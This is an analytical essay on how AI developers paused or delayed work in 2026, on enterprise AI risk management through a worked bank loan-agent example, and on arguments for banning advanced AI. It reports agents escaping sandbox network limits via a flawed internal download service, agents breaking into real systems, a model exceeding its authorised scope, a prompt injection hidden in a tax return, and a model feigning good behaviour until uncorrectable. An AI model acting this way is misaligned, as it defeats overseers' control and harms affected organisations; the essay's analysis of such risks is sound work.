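On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, an agent got past its network restrictions during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September, OpenAI had also said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", which covers most use of those models with access to other software. The Associated Press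 instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Under either account, OpenAI was reacting to something its agents had already done. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the length of the pause to its own judgement.

OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release is a better sign than the pauses, because OpenAI found the problem by testing and acted before customers had the model. But OpenAI's framework has no published pass mark for staying within scope, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed badly or narrowly, or whether an earlier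 model would have failed the same test.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 19 November, according to Zvi in *AI #195*, about seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. That may be long enough to correct a model's behaviour, particularly if OpenAI had several versions in training. Outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests to know whether OpenAI corrected it.

### What Anthropic held back

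Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei says the company probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. He adds that many companies were able to secure their systems before models with such abilities became widely available.

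The hold was the longest of the year, and no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy required it, so a sceptic could suspect another motive. thezvi thinks that in several of the cases Amodei cites, the company had to act as it did for other reasons, including some that are not obvious to the public. But Anthropic did what a good conditional commitment would have required. It found a dangerous ability, limited access until it had stronger safeguards, and then widened access.

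Anthropic's stops in August were more like OpenAI's. After finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused training in the higher-risk environments where its models learn by trial and error. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post of 31 August, describes the pause as lasting several weeks. The halt had a downside for safety as well as for business, because a company learns less about its models' hacking ability while outside tests are stopped.

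The delay announced on 30 November is different because no accident prompted it. Anthropic moved pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January. Mathur reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment with human values. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

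Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that the delay cost the company little.

Tech Trenches, a critical blog, also asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders had not seen the November date and will not see training start. Anthropic had also already told investors, in its stock market filing of 26 October, that it had "recently" put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. The filing presented the delay mainly as a commercial risk, but five weeks later the same decision was presented as an example of safety leadership.

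This criticism is more convincing about how Anthropic presented its decision than about what it did. As the blog accepts, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did reschedule something. METR's evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, should also be able to see whether training has begun. But neither the legal risk nor METR's access can establish that Anthropic would have been ready to start in November if safety had not been a concern.

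The products available to customers were less affected. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, but held back some newer models from general release. Scripps News describes this as a pause to let safety measures keep up, and Tech Trenches says it will last until the misuse filters improve. Customers might notice this hold, but they could not notice the other one covered by the November announcement.

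### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, repeats the claim but relies on the newspaper's headline and opening lines. The company's filings are better evidence and support the claim, although "activated" overstates what happened.

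Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of an Anthropic filing. In an amended version, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, which covers a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects such a doubling. Anthropic did not think that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

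Using a forecast is sensible here because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic warned in its first filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it added in a version from 2 November that this had happened before. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted forecasts of this kind from METR's assessment.

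Meeting the threshold did not stop any training. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this point to keep records of critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and automated attacks on its own filters that work better than its bug bounties. The automated attacks were ready in October, but the roadmap goal for central records and AI monitoring was still open on 19 October. Unless Anthropic finished it in the following three weeks, the company declared the threshold met before one of its main safeguards was ready. Under a strict conditional commitment, that would have been a reason to stop training.

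The policy requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, including when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. The current competition makes that unlikely. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Public models are an imperfect guide to how fast research is going inside the companies, but with a rival this close, Anthropic would struggle to show that it had a safe lead. In February, Zvi had described the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and the first use of its most important threshold fits that description.

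The pre-training delay doesn't appear to be the missing response to the threshold. Anthropic had disclosed the delay by 26 October, when it had not yet stated in its filing that it had met the threshold, and Amodei gave different reasons for the delay. The two decisions may come from the same worry about speed, but the policy didn't make one lead to the other.

Anthropic also made its determination rather quietly. Investors learned the result before the public had an explanation, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages by 12 November. But co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a week earlier to publish an analysis of where the company stood against its policy "in the coming weeks", ETV Bharat reports, and more reports would follow, according to the filing.

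The timing attracted criticism. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, led by their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, and published the day before the listing. It has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of publicly warning about uncontrollable systems while privately telling possible investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic said in private, but it said publicly in its prospectus that each new Claude speeds up work on the next.

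### Alleged breaches of written promises

Accusations that a company has broken its own framework often depend on how its wording is interpreted. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required at that level, which were meant to protect against a model deceiving people or sabotaging their work. If so, OpenAI had also violated California's SB 53. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a High model could also work independently for long periods, and described its own wording as ambiguous. The wording may have allowed both readings, but OpenAI wrote it and chose the reading that required fewer safeguards.

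Critics can also dispute when a company discloses its safety tests. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google published a short report some weeks after making the model available. It replied to the accusation that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers. The parliamentarians' complaint, however, was that the public couldn't see the test results when people started using the model.

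METR's complaint about Anthropic's August risk report is narrower. The public version said that early signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. McCandlish's reason for the company's redactions, that the details could help other developers speed up, is a better argument for withholding the causes of the acceleration than for withholding its size.

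Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed its threshold by mid-July. The August report may therefore have reached the right conclusion but made the decision look easier than it was.

Another dispute is over Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, which OpenAI matched. thezvi thinks the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because both companies still protect their intellectual property. Anthropic openly excludes model architecture and some other information, so the evaluators know what they are missing. The company has kept a useful part of the promise, and from the start it described the access as close to an employee's rather than identical.

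A more serious failure in practice is that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not work for its contractors for 11 months. The company introduced the filters in May 2025 as part of the stronger safeguards its policy called for, and the gap opened that same month. Whether Anthropic broke the policy depends on whether the safeguards had to cover people it paid to rate its models. Either way, the failure is serious because a published promise is worth little if the company doesn't know whether it is keeping it, and Anthropic believed this protection was in place when it wasn't.

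Anthropic has sometimes conceded criticism. It told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the claim back. The campaigner Nathan Calvin included the letter in his charges against the company. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed that the letter could have been handled better. He replied to the wider attack by listing costly choices, including biological filters so strict that they block legitimate scientists. Rivals advertise their looser filters to the same customers, so this safeguard costs Anthropic sales every day, although a list of pauses would not include it.

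### Rules, accidents and discretion

Of the eight stops in the table, only the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra clearly followed a written threshold. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's August halt followed accidents. The other four were discretionary, although OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra responded to a test and might have followed an internal rule that outsiders haven't seen.

In an earlier case, Anthropic delayed a release under its written policy. In February 2025, its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more tests, as the policy provided. After almost a week, the testers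 concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision "painful". The delay was short, but it came before anyone had been harmed, and the policy set out what to do if the tests had confirmed the staff's fears.

Counting stops also misses the promises that companies keep without stopping. A company that has its safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold can release the model without pausing, as Anthropic did with its stronger protections in May 2025. The eight stops may therefore make the frameworks look less effective than they are. But companies also don't report the times they should have paused and didn't, which makes the frameworks look more effective.

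Companies also have fewer rules left that could force a stop, because Anthropic and several rivals have weakened their pause clauses. Stopping now depends more on companies' discretion. Discretion has produced some restraint, including the Mythos hold, which lasted longer than any delay known to have followed a written threshold. But nobody can predict when a company will choose to stop, and a chief executive is free to decide against it, as OpenAI showed when it failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

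Defenders of the middle position can point out that companies stopped at all, and that OpenAI gave up training time in August and September while racing Anthropic. Industries often tighten their rules after an accident, and these accidents did far less damage than the ones the frameworks address. Each accident also gave the companies evidence about how their agents behave that they could not have got by arguing about thresholds. OpenAI later shelved a model because of test results, which may show that it had learned from the accidents.

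However, companies have sometimes been slow to discover incidents. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and the victim found the intrusion first. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. Another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run. A pause can't prevent anything that happens before the company notices a problem, and a more capable system might do much more in nine days.

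The pauses were also short compared with the speed-up they were meant to address. If a company that now makes progress twice as fast as it used to, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, stopped all research for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old speed in one year (2 × 46/52). Anthropic's delay affects only one stage of training, so it will slow the company less than a full six-week stop would. Six weeks can be enough to fix a known weakness in how a company stores its model weights, but it gives researchers, regulators and the rest of society little extra time.

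On this evidence, the companies' systems work better before a release than during training and testing. The companies held back Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra before general release, each time keeping a dangerous or unreliable ability from the public. The break-ins happened earlier, during tests and training runs that the companies controlled but that most of their written rules barely covered.

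## How do companies that use AI without building it manage the risk?

Most companies buy AI models, or software that contains them, so they don't have to choose between halting AI and racing to build it. They manage the risk by deciding what to use the model for, how to check its output and who is responsible for its mistakes. A bank can't make a frontier model safer by refusing to use it, because the developer will keep selling it to others.

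The harms also differ from those in developers' safety frameworks. A chatbot might misstate a fee, or an agent might pay the wrong invoice. Such mistakes can be serious for the people affected, but a company can usually correct them and pay compensation, and existing law often settles who owes what. a16z's advice to regulate the use of AI rather than its development suits this kind of risk much better than the risk of a pandemic. A company that favours laissez-faire and one that takes the middle position could therefore run their customer service in much the same way.

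### NIST's framework and the ISO standard

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is one of two general guides to this work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it for voluntary use. It has four functions: govern (set rules and responsibilities), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could hurt), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). These functions are divided into 72 desired outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of the company's AI systems. NIST says the outcomes are not a checklist, so a company can choose the ones that suit it.

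The framework is under revision. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The US Treasury published a version for financial firms in February 2026. It has 230 control objectives, grouped so that a firm can take on more of them as it uses more AI, according to the law firm Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The Treasury's version isn't binding either, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that it will influence examinations, audits and contracts.

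The other guide is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. ISO, one of its two publishers, intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products.

Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 allows an outside auditor to certify a company. A companion standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC (2025), covers audit length, follow-up checks and the withdrawal of certificates. But the certificate applies to the company's way of managing AI, not to any particular system. Two certified banks could buy the same software and get error rates of 1% and 5%, and both might keep their certificates if they had followed their procedures.

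### A loan agent, step by step

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to help with small-business loans. The agent would read each applicant's accounts and tax returns, compare the figures and draft a credit memo that a loan officer would use to decide on the loan. The bank and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow NIST's four functions.

Under "govern", the bank makes the head of lending responsible for every loan the agent works on, so nobody can later blame the supplier. It also gives a risk manager outside the lending department the power to switch the agent off, because the head of lending has sales targets to meet. Finally, the bank sets its risk tolerance: no more than 1% of lending decisions may rest on a memo with a serious error.

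Under "map", the bank decides whether to use the agent and what the agent may do. It lets the agent read files and draft memos, but not decide on loans or write to applicants. Having the agent approve and refuse loans by itself would save the most money, but American lenders have to give refused applicants the main reasons, and the bank doubts that it could reliably get those reasons from the agent.

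That choice also affects how closely a regulator is likely to look. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, published a framework with four illustrative risk tiers to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, the most critical, while AI-assisted underwriting is in Tier 2. OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the possible consequences of failure and by how much it can do alone, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

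The OCC calls all of this "super intelligence", now the federal government's term for AI in general. The term covers both a loan agent and the vastly more capable machines that catastrophists want to prohibit.

Under "measure", staff who did not build the system run it on 1,000 past applications and find serious errors in 20 memos, or 2%, which is twice the bank's tolerance. Loan officers are supposed to catch such errors, so the bank tests them by planting mistakes in memos and counting how many they notice. If they notice 60%, serious errors will affect about 0.8% of decisions, which is within the tolerance. The bank also checks whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of applicants, and it records what it couldn't test, such as whether officers become less alert after a year of mostly correct memos. If they caught only 40% of errors, 1.2% of decisions would be affected, which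 is above the tolerance.

Under "manage", the bank decides to launch the agent with conditions. An officer must sign every memo, and a second person checks a random sample each month. If the sample shows too many errors, the risk manager switches the agent off and staff write the memos themselves, so the bank has to keep enough people who can write them. The bank also plans how to correct mistakes. Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests a bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the corrections are complete.

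### Fast and slow lanes

A large company can't do all this for every tool its staff want to try. The consultancy BCG recommends tiered review, in which familiar, low-risk uses pass quickly and experts spend their time on the rest. A team answers a few questions about its proposal, and software assigns the proposal to a tier based on how much harm it could do, whether the company has seen something similar and whether proven safeguards exist.

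| Lane | Example | Review | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Summarising internal meetings | No approval needed, but the company records the use | At least 75% |
| Trust but verify | Extending an approved chatbot to a new product | Quick check, within days | Up to 20% |
| Strategic review | Drafting credit memos for small businesses | Full testing by experts from several departments | 5–15% |
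| Prohibited | An agent that changes customers' accounts without approval | Refused | Not given |

BCG sells advice on this subject and doesn't explain where its percentages come from, so they are best read as illustrations. Its reasoning is still sound. If a company receives 400 requests a year and a full review takes 40 hours, reviewing everything would take 16,000 hours, while reviewing only the riskiest 5% would take 800. BCG also warns that slow reviews drive staff to use AI without telling anyone, so that use goes unreviewed.

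The form is the weak point because the people who fill it in want a quick approval and may describe a risky use as routine. If 300 requests go through self-service and 1% should have gone to review, three risky uses get no scrutiny. The company could catch some of these by checking a random sample of self-service projects.

Companies will also differ in which AI uses they prohibit and what safeguards they require. BCG thinks most organisations should prohibit agents that start transactions without human approval. The OCC doesn't rule such agents out, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), expects examiners to pay closer attention to payment agents. The OCC doesn't attach fixed controls to its tiers, so a bank still has to decide what extra protection a Tier 1 system needs.

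### When the supplier changes the model

Tiered review approves a use of AI at one moment, but the supplier can change the model later. Suppose the supplier moves the loan agent to a newer model six months after launch. The agent has the same purpose, data and users as before, so nobody fills in a new form. The newer model is better at most things but worse at reading tables in tax returns, and the share of memos with serious errors rises from 2% to 5%. If officers still catch 60% of the errors, the rest now affect 2% of decisions, twice the bank's tolerance.

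Reusing safeguards can spread the problem. If ten other projects got quick approval because they copied the loan agent's safeguards, the update may have weakened their safeguards too. With an inventory of which uses depend on which model, the bank would at least know where to look.

The best defence is to keep the original test and rerun it whenever the model changes. On 300 past applications, the bank would expect about 6 serious errors from the old model and 15 from the new one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On 50 applications, it would expect 1 error from the old model and 2 or 3 from the new one, which is too small a difference to rule out chance.

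The bank needs to know about a change to rerun the test at the right time, but developers don't always mention small changes, as Google DeepMind's late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro showed. A change that doesn't affect weapons risk could still matter to someone who uses the model to read tax returns.

A company can also lose access to a model. After the June order to suspend Fable 5, any company whose agents relied on it needed a replacement quickly. NIST recommends contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI systems from other companies. For the loan agent, that could mean testing a second supplier's model in advance.

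### What users need from developers

The bank is responsible for its loans, but the developer has much of the information about the model. The bank may learn a lot from developers' published safety tests about how a model handles biological weapons, but almost nothing about how it handles tax returns. Some suppliers are trying to make models easier to compare. On 1 December, Nvidia launched a set of tests called Model Risk Bench. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that its risk categories, which Nvidia developed with Microsoft, are part of a public index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The index tests models on legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which helps a buyer avoid a model that refuses ordinary work. But companies that sell AI products helped choose the risk categories, and no general index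 can replace a test on the bank's own files.

Users also need to hear about incidents. In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes actions caused by an attacker. The bank would want to know if applicants at other banks had hidden a line in a tax return telling the agent to recommend the loan, and the agent had obeyed. But a contract that borrowed the federal definition might not require the supplier to report this, so the bank should also ask for notice of successful attacks.

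MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop said incident responders need access to useful evidence and a clear division of responsibilities between suppliers and customers. To reconstruct an incident, a customer with a zero data retention agreement must keep its own records of what the agent read and did, because the developer may have none.

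Companies can manage some of the risk in advance through their contracts with AI suppliers. In *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown advises banks to specify what data and accounts an agent may use and exactly when it must stop and ask a person. It also recommends that suppliers report any action outside those limits, even if the bank can claim compensation only for serious ones. Mayer Brown earns money from negotiating such contracts, but its advice that limits should be testable is sensible, because a bank can check "the agent must not waive fees" much more easily than "the agent must behave responsibly".

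A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large developer, but its regulators will still expect answers. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that American regulators are asking banks what limits they put on AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down.

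### Insurance

NIST lists transferring a risk among the ways to respond to it, and companies usually do this by buying insurance. But their policies may not cover losses from AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. The growth rate is less alarming than it sounds, because there were few such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It also doesn't show how many of the defendants only used AI rather than building it.

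Some gaps in insurance coverage come from policies written before anyone thought about AI agents. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, and a wrongly refused loan is neither. A cyber policy might pay if a criminal broke into a bank's systems, but perhaps not if the bank's agent made a mistake while using access the bank had given it. Other gaps are deliberate. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

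A bank should therefore ask its insurer before launch whether the policy covers the loan agent, and whether that cover depends on conditions such as human approval. Such conditions could improve safety, since an insurer has a reason to check the controls only if it pays for mistakes, which it does not do under a blanket exclusion.

### Paperwork or protection?

There is little good public evidence on how many ordinary companies have working AI risk programmes, or on whether those companies have fewer incidents. *ISO 42001 explained*, published by the certification company DQS, says that the number of organisations certified under ISO/IEC 42001 is still growing but gives no figure, and DQS has a commercial interest because it sells certification. In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reported that 62% of an expert panel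 disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. The organisers, who included BCG, chose the panel, and the figure reflects its members' opinions rather than a count of programmes.

Counting incidents would not settle the question either. Suppose a company with a good programme has 10 incidents a year and notices 9 of them, while a company with no programme has 20 and notices 4. The safer company would report more than twice as many. A fair study would have to search both companies' records in the same way, which few companies would want to allow.

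Critics suspect that many programmes exist mainly on paper. Ryan Carrier, who founded the nonprofit ForHumanity, told MIT Sloan Management Review that individual players "pay lip service to the idea of risk management" while working to subvert policy and standards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that the methods in use "are not proven to be effective". The NIST framework supports Strait's point, because it leaves the question of whether it works to future research. BCG complains that several departments often review the same request and reach different conclusions, which suggests that some of the effort is wasted.

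When enforcement is weak, companies are more likely to produce paperwork that does little to manage risk. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their guidance on statistical models, such as those that calculate credit scores. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The November framework covers generative AI and agents but creates no new requirements. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to reverse changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

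Banks still have to obey lending law, and the November framework gives examiners specific questions to ask. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have published their own questions and lists of documents for examining AI. Some of the answers are hard to fake. A bank can quickly write a policy for switching off its loan agent, but an examiner can ask for the results of the last drill, including how long the shutdown took and whether staff could still process loans.

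## Is the middle position too weak for the danger?

A bank can switch off a faulty AI loan agent, correct its decisions and compensate the applicants. People who want AI development halted or sharply limited think frontier developers are using much the same method for a danger where mistakes may be impossible to correct. They also argue that nobody can yet show a highly capable system to be safe, that the public never agreed to the risk, and that careful companies make a reckless race look respectable.

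Some of them have proposed this as legislation. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

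### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Many safety rules exist because something went wrong. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and get the design changed, which makes later passengers safer. If AI systems killed most people or took permanent control, nobody could use the lesson. Sanders compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where the driver should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

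Supporters of the middle position reply that developers can approach the danger in small steps and check carefully after each one. For example, Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Anthropic: Καθυστερεί η προεκπαίδευση του νέου μοντέλου* (2026) quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Researchers would use the time to run longer tests and improve protections, and regulators could extend the wait.

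The wait limits how often AI can improve its successor. If every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would allow 26, although training time would reduce all these numbers. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's plan would let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement, and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. This slightly overstates the problem, because the plan would also let a regulator block models above set capability levels, though whether that slowed companies down would depend on the levels the regulator chose.

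Small steps reduce the risk only if the developer learns something between them and acts on it. Suppose a developer takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The total risk is about 18%. If the developer instead takes 40 steps half the size, each with a 0.5% chance, the total is still about 18%. But if testing prevented half of the disasters, the risk over the original 20 steps would fall to just under 10%.

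The reply therefore works only if a warning comes before the disaster and people notice it. The break-ins of 2026 were the kind of early, limited failure that developers could learn from, although OpenAI took nine days to trace one to its own agents. Catastrophists doubt that stronger systems would give such warnings. A model that understood that its developers would correct any misbehaviour might behave well until they could no longer correct it. Developers moving in small steps would then see reassuring results until the disaster happened.

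This is mostly a factual disagreement about the order in which dangerous abilities appear and how well models can hide them. Experiments could narrow it, though results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. Agreeing on the facts wouldn't end the argument, because a 10% risk of extinction is much better than an 18% risk, but most people would still consider it far too high.

### Nobody can show that the system is safe

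The reviewers of the Future of Life Institute's safety index objected that "detection is not prevention". They doubted that studying a model's internal workings, or monitoring the reasoning it writes down, would be enough to control a highly capable system. Anthropic's safety lead, Evan Hubinger, says the company itself doesn't yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system beyond human abilities would obey its creators, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He considers the risk from current models low.

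Even ordinary safety tests are hard to get right. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's admission that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A model's score can change when testers use multiple-choice questions or reorder the answers. A test with one question per conversation can miss the risk that a user will extract dangerous information gradually. In these cases, the testers at least know what a bad answer looks like, but they might not if the model were better than they are at the task.

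Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, conclude that regulating models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. If they are right, giving the government power over releases wouldn't fix the problem, because officials would rely on the same inadequate tests.

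The usual reply is that a company can make a disaster less likely without proof of safety, because several imperfect safeguards together can lower the risk. This reply is good when the attacker is a criminal who knows about only some of the safeguards, but weaker when the attacker is a model that might understand all of them.

If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of a model's attempts to escape, only 0.8% get through. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model understands the whole system well enough to evade every safeguard, the chance of failure rises to about 10.7%, and a fourth safeguard of the same kind would only reduce it to about 10.1%. A company would gain much more from a barrier that works even when the model understands it, such as disconnecting the model from the internet.

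Such barriers are also difficult to build. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running its agents in a supposedly isolated environment. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* says the agents reportedly found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. The barriers failed, but the damage was limited, so both sides can cite the case.

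How much evidence a developer should need before going ahead depends on how much risk is acceptable. In June, Amodei proposed treating AI models like aircraft, which have to pass technical inspections before use, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But an aircraft maker has to show that its design is safe, and can't sell it merely because inspectors haven't found a fault. Applied strictly, that standard would support a ban on any superhuman system that nobody knows how to align. People who hold the middle position can accept this and still allow today's models, provided companies switch to the stricter standard before they build such a system. No company has said exactly when it would switch.

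### A risk the public never accepted

In a November 2025 interview, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* also quotes him calling AI development "an experiment" that Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on. Subjects in medical experiments must normally give consent and can withdraw, but nobody can withdraw from a world that contains superintelligence.

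Hubinger estimates the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance of killing roughly 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. His estimate is a personal judgement about the whole industry, and many experts think it is much too high. But he helps build the technology, and few of the people he thinks are in danger had any say in its development.

Drivers and power stations impose risks on strangers without asking each of them, but they do so under rules that elected governments can tighten. The objection to AI companies is strongest where no such rules exist, and some officials are trying to establish them through the courts. Eight states are suing OpenAI, as thezvi mentions in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. They want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate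 safeguards. They also want to stop OpenAI from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that those models share human values.

Companies answer that abstaining wouldn't remove the risk. If Anthropic closed, people who never agreed to its models would still be exposed to other companies' models. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei rules out doing very much on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Evidence about whether rivals would go ahead, and whether they would be more dangerous, wouldn't settle who has the right to impose the risk. A man who stores explosives in his basement can't satisfy his neighbours by telling them that the next owner would store more. A company would have a better answer if it also asked the government to inspect every AI developer, including itself.

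A delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Amodei says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, although he calls building it too fast "reckless". For a patient who dies two years before AI helps find a cure, the loss is irreversible too. But a delayed cure can still save later patients, while extinction would leave none. Testing models can't settle how many present deaths to accept for a given amount of protection against extinction, because that depends on values.

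### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Careful companies may also do harm by making the race respectable. Talented people who would refuse to work for a reckless company might join one that talks seriously about safety, and politicians might assume the experts have things under control.

Jacob Coxon's career is weak evidence that Anthropic speeds up the field. He spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry. Anthropic's reputation had therefore attracted a researcher who helped make its models more capable, but he might otherwise have kept doing the same work at OpenAI.

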